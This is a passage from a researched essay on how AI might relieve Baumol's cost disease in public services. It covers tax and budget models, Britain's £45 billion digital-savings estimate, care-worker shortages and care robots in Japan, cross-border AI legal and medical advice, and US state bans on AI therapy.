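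If people instead want services to grow in step with goods, some workers have to move. With s₀ as the starting share of workers in services and R as the rise in relative cost, (1 + g)^t, the new share is:

share = s₀R ÷ (1 − s₀ + s₀R)

With s₀ at 0.2 and R at 1.81, the share is about 31%. The 31 service workers provide 56% more service than 20 did, and the 69 goods workers, each 81% more productive, make 56% more goods than 80 did. The country has more of both, so it can afford the services. Soft Machines' *A toy model of Baumol's cost disease* explains that when goods get cheaper, people can spend some of the savings on extra services and still end up with more goods.

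But the government has to collect the money. If taxes pay for these services and nothing else, and the budget balances, the tax rate equals the share of workers in services, so it has to rise from 20% to 31%. Take-home pay still buys 56% more goods than before, but voters may notice the tax increase more than the growth.

Faster growth in the rest of the economy increases both the gains and the tax problem. The table compares 2% growth with 5%, a rate industry might reach if AI transforms its production but leaves public services as they are.

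| After 30 years | Goods productivity grows 2% a year | Goods productivity grows 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the relative cost of services | 81% | 332% |
| Tax rate if the amount of service is unchanged | 20% | 20% |
| Tax rate if services keep pace with goods | 31% | 52% |
| Rise in both goods and services if they keep pace | 56% | 160% |

At 5%, the government would have to collect more than half of all income in tax, though society would be about two and a half times as rich. An international agreement to slow AI in industry would reduce the tax increase, but only by giving up much of the growth that could pay for human officials.

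AI could also break the model's link between productivity and wages. Firms raise wages because they compete for workers, and a firm that can replace its workers with software may not need to. If output per worker quadrupled but wages bought no more goods than before, a human clerk would be no more expensive relative to goods, and there would be no cost disease. The gains would go to the software's owners, and the government would have to tax profits to get a share, which is harder if the owners can move their capital abroad.

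Economists disagree about whether taxes have to keep rising even if the link holds. As Sasaki and Mizutani describe it, the Swedish economist Assar Lindbeck argued that they do, because people will keep demanding tax-financed services in proportion to goods. On this view, the tax rate climbs until people work less or avoid the tax so much that a further increase would raise no more money. Torben Andersen, a Danish economist, replied that the public sector need not grow without end. Sasaki and Mizutani agree with him, pointing out that a government sets the tax rate first and hires as many people as the revenue allows, so public employment cannot expand by itself. They also calculate the tax rate that would make people best off if they could partly replace services with goods. In their numerical example, this rate rises from about 11% and levels off below 14%.

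Lindbeck and Andersen disagree mostly about people's preferences. Lindbeck's conclusion follows if people insist on more hospital care and teaching whenever private goods such as phones improve. Andersen's is more plausible if they will accept some of one in place of the other. In the model, a government that does nothing keeps its tax rate and its existing services. In practice, an ageing population needs more care to maintain the same standard. Japan's public services grew from about 13% of employment in 2000 to 20% in 2020. Sasaki and Mizutani trace the increase to welfare and nursing care, while the shares of public administration and education fell.

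### What the price data show

In *Baumol's Diseases* (2008), Nordhaus tested the theory on American industries from 1948 to 2001. He found clear evidence of the cost disease, since prices rose faster where productivity grew slowly. According to IPPR, when an industry's productivity grew one percentage point more slowly, its relative price rose about one point faster. Output in the slow industries also grew less than elsewhere, whereas Baumol had assumed that services would keep pace with goods. The shift towards slow industries still lowered the country's productivity growth by slightly more than half a percentage point a year.

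*Productivity growth in Europe* (Hennessy, Lawless and O'Connor, January 2026) repeated the exercise for 16 sectors in European countries between 1995 and 2020. When labour productivity in a sector grew one percentage point faster, its prices grew about 0.18 points more slowly. In six of the richer countries the figure was 0.41. These effects are in the expected direction but much smaller than the model implies. One likely reason is that the calculation controls for each sector, which removes the lasting differences between sectors such as health care and manufacturing that the theory is about.

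Hennessy and colleagues found no significant drag on overall growth. They recalculated each country's productivity growth as if its sectors had kept their 1995 shares of output, and the result barely changed. Productive industries had even increased their share of total spending, though Baumol expected it to fall. The economist Georg Duernecker concluded instead that the move into services since the 1970s strongly reduced productivity growth in most European countries. The studies may not conflict much, because the economy changed less after 1995 than over the longer period.

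For public offices, the result about prices matters more than the result about growth. A country can grow at a healthy rate while its schools and courts take up a rising share of the budget. Hennessy and colleagues expect ageing to affect public finances more than it affects productivity.

All these studies depend on measuring the output of services, but governments provide most of theirs free. Parker (2026), in *Measuring up*, contrasts an umbrella maker, whose output can be valued by its sales, with a school system, which has costs but no sales. Statisticians have often assumed that such output is worth what it cost to produce. Measured productivity then cannot grow, and measured prices rise with wages, so the figures show the cost disease even if teachers have become much better at teaching. Britain's statistical office now counts services directly where it can, such as knee operations,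 and adjusts for how well patients do afterwards.

Critics of Baumol argue that adjusting for quality would remove much of the cost disease, since a hospital stay today achieves far more than one in 1967. This is a strong argument that health care has improved, but it does little to help a finance minister fund it. Baumol replied that unadjusted figures are the relevant ones if the concern is rising cost, because nurses must be paid in full however much healthier their patients are.

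### The £45 billion estimate

AI looks like a natural cure, because it could raise productivity in activities where Baumol expected little growth. The *State of digital government review* (2025), from Britain's technology department, DSIT, estimated that full digitisation could bring the public sector more than £45 billion a year in savings and productivity gains. The estimate covers digital technology in general, including simpler procedures and online forms, as well as AI.

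Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target* describes a letter in which a minister later explained the method to a parliamentary committee. About £36 billion would come from simplifying and automating work, £4 billion from moving services to cheaper online channels and £6 billion from reducing fraud and error. Officials had analysed central government, the health service and the police, then scaled the results up to the whole public sector. They called £36 billion the conservative figure and put the upper limit at £72 billion. They gave no date for achieving any of the savings. Laura Gilbert, the government's former head of AI, told the committee that the method was "perfectly good" but also "a guess". She expected some easy gains, followed by many projects in which a year and a half of investment might save 1%.

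When officials save time, the government gains money to spend elsewhere only if an office pays out less as a result, for instance because it needs fewer staff. Such savings are called "cashable". Dunton (2025), in *Automating 'routine tasks' could save £36bn a year, DSIT minister says*, reports that ministers expected a "sizable proportion" of the £45 billion to be cashable but gave no figure, and that the projects would need substantial investment first.

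The Treasury did not put the headline figure into its plans. In a written answer, *Public Sector*, Darren Jones (2025), then chief secretary to the Treasury, called it a long-term estimate and said that departments would instead find savings of at least 5% by 2028–29. Baringa, a consultancy, calculates in *Is AI really the answer to government efficiency targets?* (2026) that the departments' planned savings total almost £14 billion a year, less than a third of the headline figure, and doubts that they have a clear way to achieve even that with AI. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found in *Rewiring the state*, published in June 2026, that the government had no detailed, measurable plan for its digital reforms.

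Parker works at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that reviewed the evidence behind such estimates in May 2026. The institute found that studies usually measure time or cost, rarely check whether the service improved, and seldom count the technology's lifetime cost. Some researchers ask staff to guess how much time they saved, without letting them answer that a task took longer. Others ask an AI system to judge which parts of a job AI could do, often without consulting anyone who does that job. AI companies also shape much of the research. Markson (2026), in *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'*, also reports a concern that the civil service now has tools that automate such estimates, so a flawed method can spread quickly.

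In a trial between September and December 2024, the British government gave 20,000 civil servants Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for office software, and they reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade studied its own users more closely and found no evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive. Staff wrote some documents faster with Copilot but analysed spreadsheets more slowly and with more mistakes.

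Even if the 26-minute saving is real, it is about 6% of a working day. If every public employee saved that much, including nurses and police officers who spend little time at a desk, it would offset only about three years of the cost disease at 2% growth. The saving would lower the cost of a service once, while the productivity gap widens every year. To end the cost disease, AI would have to keep improving public services about as fast as it improves everything else. That is possible if the models keep getting better and offices keep reorganising around them, but a three-month trial is too short to show it.

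### Savings from drafting and savings from deciding

The government's £36 billion figure does not separate work that AI would prepare for officials from decisions it would make in their place. In *The Agentic State*, Mordechai and O'Brien (2026) argue that assistance is not enough, because faster briefings do not shorten a backlog. Their employer has an interest in selling more ambitious systems, but the point is reasonable for an office whose delays come from cases waiting between desks.

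How much an office can save without delegating decisions depends on how its staff spend their time. Suppose an official spends 60 minutes on a benefits claim, 45 of them gathering documents and writing the letter and 15 weighing the case. If AI takes over the first part and the official spends another 10 minutes checking its work against the file, the claim takes 25 minutes of staff time. Its labour cost falls by 58%, and a person still decides. Ignoring the price of the software, the claim would take 44 years to become as expensive again, relative to goods, if growth elsewhere were 2% a year, and 18 years if it were 5%.

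AI assistance could hold off the cost disease in paperwork for a long time. It helps much less where the service is a person's time, as in a court hearing or a visit to a frail pensioner.

Once AI does the drafting, the official's 25 minutes of review are the whole remaining labour cost, so a manager looking for the next saving has nothing else to cut. She can cut review time without abolishing the review, by raising the number of claims per day until the official has five minutes for each and approves nearly everything. Parker describes an early version of this in social work. Social workers hoped that transcription software would give them more time with families, but some managers suggested using the time for larger caseloads.

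Fraud control, which accounts for £6 billion of the British estimate, carries a particular risk because the saving grows with the number of payments an office stops or recovers. If software only flags suspicious claims, the office must still pay people to investigate them, which is expensive. An estimate that counted the money recovered but not the errors would have made even Robodebt appear to save money.

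### Whether a tight budget forces adoption

Rising costs make automation attractive, but they do not force it in the two-sector model, because the country can pay for every human official and still have 56% more of both goods and services. Baumol worried that governments would not realize this. IPPR quotes his warning that citizens may lose health care and education that "appear to be unaffordable, when in fact they are not".

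Higher taxes are the most direct way to keep human staff. Denmark and France collect well over 40% of national income in tax, and the United States about a quarter, so rich democracies can sustain very different rates. An increase of 11 percentage points over 30 years would still be large, and much harder to accept if growth is uneven. A worker whose pay rises with productivity would take home more despite the increase, but one whose pay buys no more than it did 30 years ago would lose 14% of her take-home pay if her tax rate rose from 20% to 31%. If AI leaves many people in her position, a majority may vote for cheaper, AI-run offices, even though the country as a whole could afford human staff.

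Borrowing can pay for a temporary gap between spending and revenue, but not for one that widens every year. Suppose the tax rate stays at 20% while services keep pace with goods, and the interest rate equals the economy's growth rate. After 30 years, the government would have added debt worth about 165% of a year's national income, and its yearly spending would exceed its revenue by 11% of national income.

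A country can also let services fall behind. At a constant tax rate, the model country keeps the services it had, so it loses only relative to what it might have had. But people compare a public clinic with what they can buy elsewhere. Those who can afford it may turn to private doctors and tutors and become less willing to pay taxes for services they no longer use. Private services are subject to the same cost disease, so this shifts the cost from the public budget to households without reducing it, though the cost may then be easier to ignore.

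A parliament can make any of these choices, but the head of an office can make few of them. The British government has told departments to cut their administration budgets by at least 16% in real terms by 2029–30. A manager given that instruction cannot raise taxes or borrow, and if the law fixes what her office must provide, she cannot offer much less of it. Automation may be the only option she has left. But the pressure comes from her own government's budget, which the next parliament can change without any other country's agreement.

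## Ageing populations and the shortage of care workers

An ageing country can run short of carers as well as money. The cost disease means a care home has to pay more for each carer but can still hire one, whereas in a shortage too few people apply at the wage the home offers. Japanese law requires nursing homes to have one carer for every three residents. Under such a rule, a home with 60 beds that finds only 17 of the 20 carers it needs can admit 51 people, and the other nine have to rely on relatives or go without care. If a machine would let 17 carers look after 60 people safely, those nine face a choice between care that involves a machine and no professional care.

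Shortages usually end when employers raise pay. Care homes often can't do this because the government sets the price of care. Japan's Welfare and Medical Service Agency surveyed 935 nursing homes in late 2025 and found that 64.0% were short of staff (溝川, 2026, *2025年度 特別養護老人ホームの人材確保に関する調査について*). That was a smaller share than the year before, but the average gap in those homes had grown from 3.6 workers to 5.5. Among the short-staffed homes, 77.9% blamed wages below those in other industries, and 8.4% were considering shrinking or closing, up from 4.6% in 2022. Only a quarter of the operators replied, so the exact shares are uncertain.

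Some people are already receiving less care. According to ARC Watching's *介護事業での人材確保実行策の検討状況* (2025), home visits have declined in Japanese cities as well as in mountain villages and on islands, mainly because providers lack staff.

### Projections and their assumptions

The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *第９期介護保険事業計画に基づく介護職員の必要数について*, published in July 2024, estimates that Japan will need 2.72 million care workers in fiscal 2040, 570,000 more than it had in 2022. The 570,000 is the growth Japan needs, though it is often called a shortage. It would equal the shortage only if the workforce stayed at its 2022 size. The ministry counted about 2.126 million care workers in fiscal 2023, a fall of 29,000 from a year earlier and the first since long-term care insurance began in 2000.

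The Japanese projection is based on municipalities' plans for how much care they will provide, from which prefectures calculate how many staff are needed. It therefore depends on how much care municipalities expect families to provide, and it can't show how many people would take the jobs at a higher wage. The previous projection for the same year, in the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *第８期介護保険事業計画に基づく介護職員の必要数について*, was 2.80 million, so the estimate fell by 80,000 between two rounds of planning.

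An older OECD projection estimated that member countries would need 13.5 million more care workers by 2040, an increase of 60%, if they kept their existing ratio of carers to older people. That ratio varies widely between countries. More recent OECD figures show that in 2023 member countries had an average of 5 care workers per 100 people aged 65 and over, but Norway had 13.0 and Greece 0.2. Ageing alone could hardly change demand by as much as the gap between these two ratios, so the amount of paid care a country needs depends heavily on what it expects relatives to do.

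Keeping today's ratio of care workers to older people would preserve today's gaps in care. In an OECD chapter, Lis reports that a quarter of older people with severe limitations receive neither professional nor family care. The chapter's projections of demand account for economic growth as well as ageing. The OECD expects better health to offset only part of the growth in care needs.

In January 2024, Germany's Federal Statistical Office projected that the country would need about 2.15 million nurses and carers by 2049, including those in hospitals, a third more than in 2019. It projected a shortage of about 280,000 if the occupation keeps attracting people as it did in the 2010s, and about 690,000 if it attracts only the same share of a shrinking population. The difference of 410,000 depends on how many people choose the job, which a government can influence.

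### Which parts of care machines can do

The table divides care into six kinds of work. The last column shows how many homes in the Japanese survey used each kind of equipment.

| Task | What machines do | What people still do | Share of homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting | Take a resident's weight, or support the carer's back | Decide when to move the person, and steady them | 25.2% |
| Night monitoring | Raise an alarm when someone leaves bed or falls | Go to the room and help | 70.6% |
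| Records | Store notes and prepare bills; newer programs draft notes from speech | Check that the notes are right | 95.1% |
| Medication | Release sorted doses at set times and warn of a missed one | Prescribe, and deal with a refusal | No figure |
| Company | Talk, play music or respond to touch | Visit, and notice when someone is unhappy | 18.5%, including some monitoring robots |
| Judging a person's wishes | Very little, beyond finding earlier notes | Almost everything | No figure |

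Most of these machines make the work easier for staff but leave most decisions to them. When a carer uses a hoist to help a man out of bed, she still chooses when to lift him and can stop if he is frightened. The hoist does the lifting, and she may have more time to talk to him.

Night monitoring is different because the software effectively decides whom the carer visits. Suppose a home used to check every resident every two hours and now waits for alarms. If the sensors detect 95 of every 100 falls, staff reach those 95 people within minutes, rather than after an hour on average. The other five may lie on the floor until morning. Residents are probably safer overall, but nobody checks on those whose alarms stay silent. The home could keep one or two rounds a night as a check, though a manager short of staff will be tempted to drop them.

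Technology that eases carers' work can also lead to lower staffing. Since April 2024, Japan has let some private care homes that use monitoring devices and other technology employ 10% fewer carers than the usual minimum. The homes must first show in a trial that neither residents nor staff are worse off.

The evidence for robot companions is mixed. In 2017 Wendy Moyle and her colleagues published a trial of 415 people with dementia in Australian care homes. Some received Paro, a robot seal that moves and makes sounds when stroked, while others received the same seal switched off. The working seal held people's attention better, but on several other measures it did little or no better than the switched-off one. New York State has given several hundred older people ElliQ, a newer home device that can hold a conversation, and most users told the state that it made them less lonely. There was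 no comparison group, so it is hard to know how much of this was due to the device and how much to the attention that came with joining the programme.

The most important decisions in elder care are about what a person wants. A woman with dementia who refuses a bath may be cold or embarrassed, or may not want one that day. A carer who has known her for a year can often tell why. Software is bad at this, partly because much of what it would need to know is not written down. The clearest case of software deciding for older people is Australia's algorithm for funding help at home, which the government justified on grounds of consistency, not a shortage of assessors.

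### Nursing homes with robots

The best evidence on what happens to staff when care homes buy robots comes from Japan. In *Robots and labor in the service sector*, Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026) examined 857 nursing homes in 2017, when 26% had at least one robot. They defined robots broadly. The most common type monitored residents in bed, and only 7.7% of homes had a robot for lifting.

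Homes with robots were larger and more likely to have a personnel manager, so simply comparing them with homes without robots would be misleading. Eggleston and colleagues therefore used differences in subsidies between prefectures. From 2015, some prefectures paid part of the price of care robots, typically half, up to ¥100,000 (about $1,000) each. Prefectures' plans for 2017 ranged from no subsidised robots to more than one per nursing home. One more planned robot per home raised the probability that a home had a robot by about 43 percentage points.

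The method then attributes differences in staffing between generous and less generous prefectures to the robots. For example, if a subsidy plan raises the share of homes with robots by 10 percentage points and average staffing by 2.8%, the implied effect of adopting robots is a 28% increase in a home's staffing. This works only if the subsidies affect staffing only through robots. Prefectures with and without subsidies had similar labour markets, and the calculation adjusts for other subsidies that could have helped homes recruit.

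On this method, adopting robots raised the number of care workers by about 28% and the number of nurses by about 39%. All the growth was among staff on flexible contracts, many of them part-time. Adopting robots also made managers about 26 percentage points less likely to call staff retention a problem. Turnover fell slightly, but the change was not statistically significant.

These effects look too large. Only about a third of managers reported a retention problem to begin with, so the estimate implies that robots nearly eliminated it. The average home had about 12 care workers on flexible contracts, a number that robots would have roughly doubled. A few bed sensors seem unlikely to have had such effects alone. The survey counted people rather than hours, so a home that replaced one full-time carer with two part-time carers would appear to have grown. The finding that robots did not reduce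 employment is more believable than the size of the increase.

In an earlier version of their study, *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka also found that robots lowered the monthly wages of regular nurses. They interpreted this as a sign of lighter work, but lower pay would not help a nursing home that already struggles to recruit.

A second study, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston's *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (2024), followed homes over time and found that those with robots restrained residents less often and had fewer cases of pressure ulcers. Carers also shifted their effort towards work that needs human contact. These are correlations, and a well-run home might both buy robots and treat its residents better. Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston also report in a research brief that robots meant to help residents move about were associated with more falls.

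The anthropologist James Wright saw a less successful case during seven months in a Japanese care home that was trying out Paro, a humanoid robot called Pepper and a lifting robot called Hug. More than 80% of the carers had back pain, but they rejected Hug, perhaps more firmly than the other two robots, as Wright recounts in an interview with Danely, in *Relatives and Robots*. Many wanted to lift residents with their own hands, and one felt that the robot moved people "like a piece of luggage". Staff also had to clean, store, update and move the robots, which left less time for residents. *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?* (Hundt, 2024), a review of Wright's book, describes how the robots increased the workload and were eventually sent back.

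Wright studied one home, but his account suggests a weakness in the surveys. When Eggleston and colleagues asked more than 700 managers in January 2020, over 85% agreed that lifting robots reduced the physical burden on staff. A manager may believe this even if the home's robot is not being used. A survey of current robot owners also misses homes that tried a robot and returned it.

The results are easier to reconcile when separated by task. The carers Wright met didn't object to technology in general. They used tablets for records and later accepted robot vacuum cleaners. In the 2025 survey, records software and sensors are by far the most common equipment. Machines seem to spread most easily when they do work that carers don't value or can't do themselves, such as watching 60 beds at once.

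### Pay, migration and family care

A democracy can respond to a shortage of carers by paying them more. ARC Watching reports that a Japanese care worker earned ¥303,000 a month in 2024, including bonuses, which was ¥83,000 less than the average for all industries. Japan had the equivalent of about 1.63 million full-time care workers in 2022, according to the Ministry's projection. Raising all of their pay to that average would cost about ¥1.6 trillion a year, roughly a quarter of 1% of Japan's national output. That is a large sum for a care budget, but a rich country can easily afford it.

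Japan has so far chosen to do less. Its fee increase for 2026 allows raises of up to ¥19,000 a month, which would close less than a quarter of the gap even if pay elsewhere stayed the same. OECD (2024) slides show that personal care workers in other countries also generally earn less than their national average wage.

Higher pay cannot increase the number of people of working age. But the 570,000 extra carers Japan needs are less than 1% of its present workforce, so it could staff its care homes if other employers managed with fewer people. Some of those employers are exporters, and losing staff would add to the pressure on them to automate. Relying on human carers may therefore speed up delegation to AI in domains exposed to international competition.

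Countries can also recruit abroad. In the Japanese survey, 65.1% of homes employed foreigners in 2025, up from 44.9% in 2021. Britain moved faster, opening its care visa to ordinary care workers in early 2022. The share of vacant posts in English social care fell from over 10% to about 7% within three years. In July 2025 the government closed the route to new applicants abroad, amid widespread exploitation of migrant carers and political pressure to reduce immigration. Migration can therefore relieve a shortage quickly, but voters may not accept it.

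Countries compete for these workers. A Filipino carer can choose between several countries that want her, and her choice depends on pay, visas and whether her family can come. Japan is not always attractive enough to keep foreign workers. Eggleston and colleagues cite evidence that many foreign nurses left after passing its national examination, partly because of the workload and language demands. They also mention a Korean forecast of a substantial shortage of care workers by 2028, so South Korea may recruit more from the same countries. The Japan Times (2024) reports an official estimate that Japan will be almost a million foreign workers short across all industries in 2040. The estimated gap had more than doubled in two years because economies such as Vietnam and Myanmar had grown more slowly than expected. Slower growth can reduce emigration, probably in part because very poor people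 often can't afford to leave.

Countries thus compete for elder care workers, though hardly at all for customers. It is much less clear that this competition forces a country to use AI. If German care homes use machines that reduce the strain on carers' backs, migrants may prefer Germany to Japan. But if the machines let Germany manage with fewer carers, it will recruit fewer migrants and leave more for Japan. Wright (2019), in *Robots vs migrants?*, questions the common assumption that a country must choose between robots and migrants. The subsidy study partly supports him, since homes with robots were more likely to employ migrants, although the robots do not seem to have been the cause.

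Families already provide much of the care. Germany pays people who arrange their own care between €347 and €990 a month, depending on their needs, and they can pass the money on to relatives. At the end of 2023, relatives alone looked after about 3.1 million of the 5.7 million Germans who qualified for care benefits. This lets people rather than machines provide the care at a low cost to the state, but relatives may have to give up paid work. Danely describes Japanese families who have provided care around the clock for years. As families get smaller, more old people will also have no relatives to ask for help.

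### Does ageing force delegation?

A shortage of care workers can force an individual care home to delegate work to AI. A home that depends on a fixed fee and gets no applicants can't raise pay by much or change the visa rules. The problem is worst where young people have moved away. Among short-staffed homes outside Japan's higher-wage districts, 10.3% were considering shrinking or closing. A sensor that lets one person cover the night shift may keep such a home open, and its residents would probably rather have the sensor than move to a distant town.

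A rich country as a whole has more choice. It can raise the fee, admit more carers, pay relatives, or do all three. Ageing makes each option more expensive, and voters may refuse to pay for any of them. If they also reject the machines, they have chosen less care. But a majority that wants human carers can still have them if it accepts higher taxes or more immigration, at least for a shortage on the scale Japan projects. This would be harder if the workforce shrank much faster than expected and migrants stopped coming.

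Even a severe shortage puts more pressure on some parts of care than on others. Lifting, night rounds and paperwork take many hours, so machines can save a lot of labour there. Deciding whether a confused resident really wants to stay in bed takes a few minutes and mostly requires a carer who knows him. High turnover threatens that knowledge. More than half of the staff who left the surveyed Japanese homes in fiscal 2024 had worked there for less than three years.

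## Legal, medical and teaching services delivered from abroad

A lawyer can explain a lease by phone and a doctor can discuss a rash by video, whereas a carer has to be in the room to lift a nursing home resident. Foreign lawyers and doctors have taken little of this remote work so far, partly because few of them have the right language, training and licence. Software that answers legal and medical questions in almost any language could take much more of it, which would expose this advice to foreign competition even if courtrooms and clinics stay local.

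### Offshoring before chatbots

The American economist Alan Blinder asked whether a provider can deliver a service electronically over long distances with little or no loss of quality. Blinder (2007), in *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?*, sorted 817 occupations with up to three questions:

1. Does the worker have to be at a particular place in the United States? A taxi driver and a nurse do, so their jobs stay.
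2. If not, does the worker have to be near the rest of the work unit? A proofreader does not, so the job can easily move.
3. If the worker does have to be near the unit, must the whole unit be in the United States? Most factories can move abroad, but an oil field cannot.

Blinder estimated that about 29 million of the 130 million jobs, or 22%, could move abroad. Including jobs that probably have to stay raises the share to 29%. He put doctors and college professors among the more than 70% of workers tied to a particular place, and he considered physical presence necessary for arguing a case in court.

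These were judgments, and Blinder acknowledged how they could be wrong. He accepted that colleges could already teach electronically, and wondered whether he believed or only hoped that this was much worse than teaching in person. He also ruled out breakthroughs, such as a lifelike hologram of a professor in Bangalore.

The trade economist Richard Baldwin expected many more jobs to move. He argues that goods crossed borders first, then factories, and that offices are next. He calls this "telemigration", meaning that people in one country work in offices in another. Trade for Development News' *Globalisation, Robotics and Pathways to Development* reports his view that it will disrupt office work in rich countries as much as earlier globalisation disrupted factory work. In a Quartz interview carried by the World Economic Forum (2019), Baldwin described software that does office work as part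 of the same change. In June 2024 he was still describing growth in services trade as a coming shift, according to Markus’ Academy's *The 3rd Big Shift in Globalization* (2025).

Telemigration has been slower than the forecasts suggested. Economic Innovation Group's *Overboard on Offshore Fears* (2023) concludes that Blinder was right that technology would let people do more work remotely but wrong to focus on offshoring, since remote jobs can also spread to other parts of the United States. Baldwin and Dingel (2021), in *Telemigration and development*, offer an explanation based on the gravity equation, a standard model of trade. Leaving out the adjustment for competing suppliers, it says:

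trade in services ∝ (trade cost)^(1 − σ) × origin's income from such work × destination's spending on it

If σ, the price sensitivity of demand, is 5, a 10% fall in trade costs raises trade by 52%. A country that bought 1% of its legal advice abroad would then buy only about 1.5%. Jobs that people can do remotely also tend to need good language and persuasion skills, so a public relations specialist in Hanoi cannot easily replace one in Seattle. But Baldwin and Dingel show that in a model with different assumptions about which countries are good at what, a small fall in costs can cause a large shift in trade.

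AI weakens both of the main reasons for expecting a small effect. The number of qualified foreign workers limits telemigration but not software. A clinic in Manila that advises patients in Manchester needs another doctor for every few dozen extra patients a day, while a chatbot company needs only more computing time, which typically costs a few cents per answer. Language is also much less of an obstacle for AI. Local knowledge still matters, but a company can add it once and use it for all its clients in a country.

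Remote work may also make firms more likely to adopt generative AI. Schubert (2026), in *Organizational Technology Ladders*, estimates that when American firms raised the remote share of their hiring by 10 percentage points in 2021–2022, the share of their job advertisements that mentioned generative AI two years later rose by 0.4 percentage points. The study covers hiring within the United States, so it is only indirect evidence about services supplied from abroad.

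### Distance, licences and acts with legal force

AI removes distance more completely than it removes any other barrier. The WTO's *The General Agreement on Trade in Services* (2013) uses the term "cross-border supply" for services that reach a client abroad without anyone travelling, such as remote medical advice or training. Baldwin puts telemigration in the same category, and a foreign chatbot that answers a tenancy question seems to fit it too.

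A state can keep licensing as a barrier to services from abroad, although it works differently for software. If a foreign doctor treats patients by video, the patients' country can demand a licence and later withdraw it. A chatbot has no individual practitioner to license, so the state has to regulate the company, approve the product or restrict what the company may claim about it.

The WTO agreement on services recognises governments' right to regulate and allows measures necessary to protect health. In sectors that a country has opened to foreigners, licensing rules must rest on objective criteria and be no more burdensome than necessary to ensure quality. A complete ban carries more legal risk than licensing. In 2005 the WTO's appeal judges ruled that an American ban on online gambling amounted to a quota of zero in a sector the United States had opened. A country that had opened legal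 advice to cross-border supply could face a similar complaint if it banned AI legal advice, so its earlier trade promises may narrow its choices.

Acts with legal force remain under domestic control because they take effect only if the state recognises them. A foreign chatbot can suggest an antibiotic, but a pharmacist needs a valid prescription. The chatbot can teach a whole chemistry course but can't award a recognised degree, and it can write a speech for a hearing but has no right to address the court. Unless the law changed, these limits would remain even if the software became better than any professional.

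Psychotherapy is less protected from foreign competition because the service is mostly conversation and usually doesn't end in a prescription or certificate. Once therapy can be delivered from anywhere, licensing is almost the only barrier left. This may help explain why American states have passed so many laws about AI therapy.

### An eviction notice in Leeds

Suppose a tenant in Leeds owes two and a half months' rent and receives an eviction notice. She photographs it and asks an American chatbot what to do. The distance is no obstacle, and she has an answer within a minute.

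A tenant in England who is two months behind on her rent may get a wrong answer from a chatbot because the law has just changed. Until the end of April 2026, a court generally had to evict a tenant who was that far behind. The threshold is now three months, so the court no longer has to evict her for these arrears, but it still can if it finds eviction reasonable. A chatbot that relies on old web pages may tell her that her case is hopeless, while one that looks up the current law may advise her well and can draft a letter to the landlord and a defence for the court.

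Licensing does little to stop AI services based abroad from giving legal or medical advice. English law lets anyone give general legal advice and reserves only certain activities for authorised people, including conducting a court case for someone else. In many American states, however, unlicensed advice about a particular person's case can count as unauthorised practice of law. Since October 2025, OpenAI's rules have forbidden tailored legal or medical advice without a licensed professional's involvement, but ChatGPT has continued to answer such questions.

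The tenant does not strictly need a lawyer, because she can sign her own defence and speak for herself at the hearing. Anyone else who speaks for her normally has to be an authorised lawyer or get the court's permission. The government pays for advice and representation for people who face eviction, whatever their income, but only from providers that hold a government contract.

A local lawyer is also accountable in ways a chatbot is not. Solicitors must carry insurance, and a regulator can end their careers. In June 2025 the High Court in London referred lawyers to their regulators after they cited nonexistent cases, including in a homeless man's housing claim. If a chatbot invents a case and a tenant relies on it, she may lose her home and have nobody in England to hold responsible.

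### How many people ask chatbots

Around half of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, and a quarter used them daily, according to National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy*. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT about health. In an American survey published in November 2025, 13% of people aged 12 to 21 had used a chatbot for mental health advice, which implies about 5.4 million users.

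A 2025 study by OpenAI and academic economists found that about 10% of the ChatGPT messages it examined were requests for tutoring or teaching. The study had no separate category for law, so it does not measure how many people ask legal questions.

Many of these users would not otherwise have paid a professional. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that poor Americans got too little or no help with 92% of their serious civil legal problems. A chatbot that helps with some of those problems takes few clients from lawyers.

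Homework help shows that competition from chatbots can also quickly shrink a business that already relies on workers abroad. Chegg, an American company, sold students answers from tens of thousands of freelance experts, many of them in India, an example of Baldwin's telemigration. It cut 22% of its staff in May 2025 and another 45% in October, and blamed AI and a loss of visitors from Google.

### The Illinois law on AI therapy

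Illinois has one of the strictest laws on AI therapy. Its *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which the governor signed in August 2025, prohibits anyone from offering therapy "to the public in this State", including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it.

Illinois law lets therapists use AI for scheduling, billing and notes. If a session is recorded or transcribed, they need the client's written consent before using AI for notes and similar support, but not for scheduling or billing. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it. AI may not make therapeutic decisions on its own, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect their emotions. IDFPR's *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), the state regulator's announcement, presents the law as protection for patients.

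The law firm HeplerBroom advises that Illinois's ban on AI therapy covers any provider that serves Illinois residents, wherever it is based, so foreign companies would face the same rule as local ones. Some companies have complied. Particle.news' *Illinois Launches Complaint-Based Enforcement of AI Therapy Ban* reports that Ash Therapy, an AI therapy provider, blocked users in Illinois while it waited for clarity about the rules.

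The Daily Herald reports that enforcement depends on complaints. The regulator can fine a company up to $10,000 per violation after a hearing. The Act does not define what counts as one violation, so a company with 1,000 Illinois users could owe up to $10 million if each user counted separately, or at most $10,000 if the whole service counted as one violation. A foreign company with no American assets might ignore even a large fine, because courts often refuse to enforce another country's penalties.

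The Act also exempts self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy, so a general chatbot that never calls itself a therapist may remain available, even if people use it as one. The Daily Herald reports doubts about whether a disclaimer would be enough to escape the ban.

Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, counted seven states with bans by November. The word "ban" covers quite different rules, as the National Law Review's overview shows:

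| State | Rule |
|---|---|
| Nevada | Companies may not provide AI mental health chatbots or claim that AI can provide therapy |
| Illinois, Maine, Rhode Island, Vermont | A qualified professional must provide therapy |
| Colorado | Companies may not present AI as a therapist, and health plans will not be allowed to pay for AI therapy |
| Tennessee | Companies may not present AI as a therapist |
| Utah, not on Ruder's list | Companies may offer AI mental health chatbots if the chatbot discloses that it is AI |

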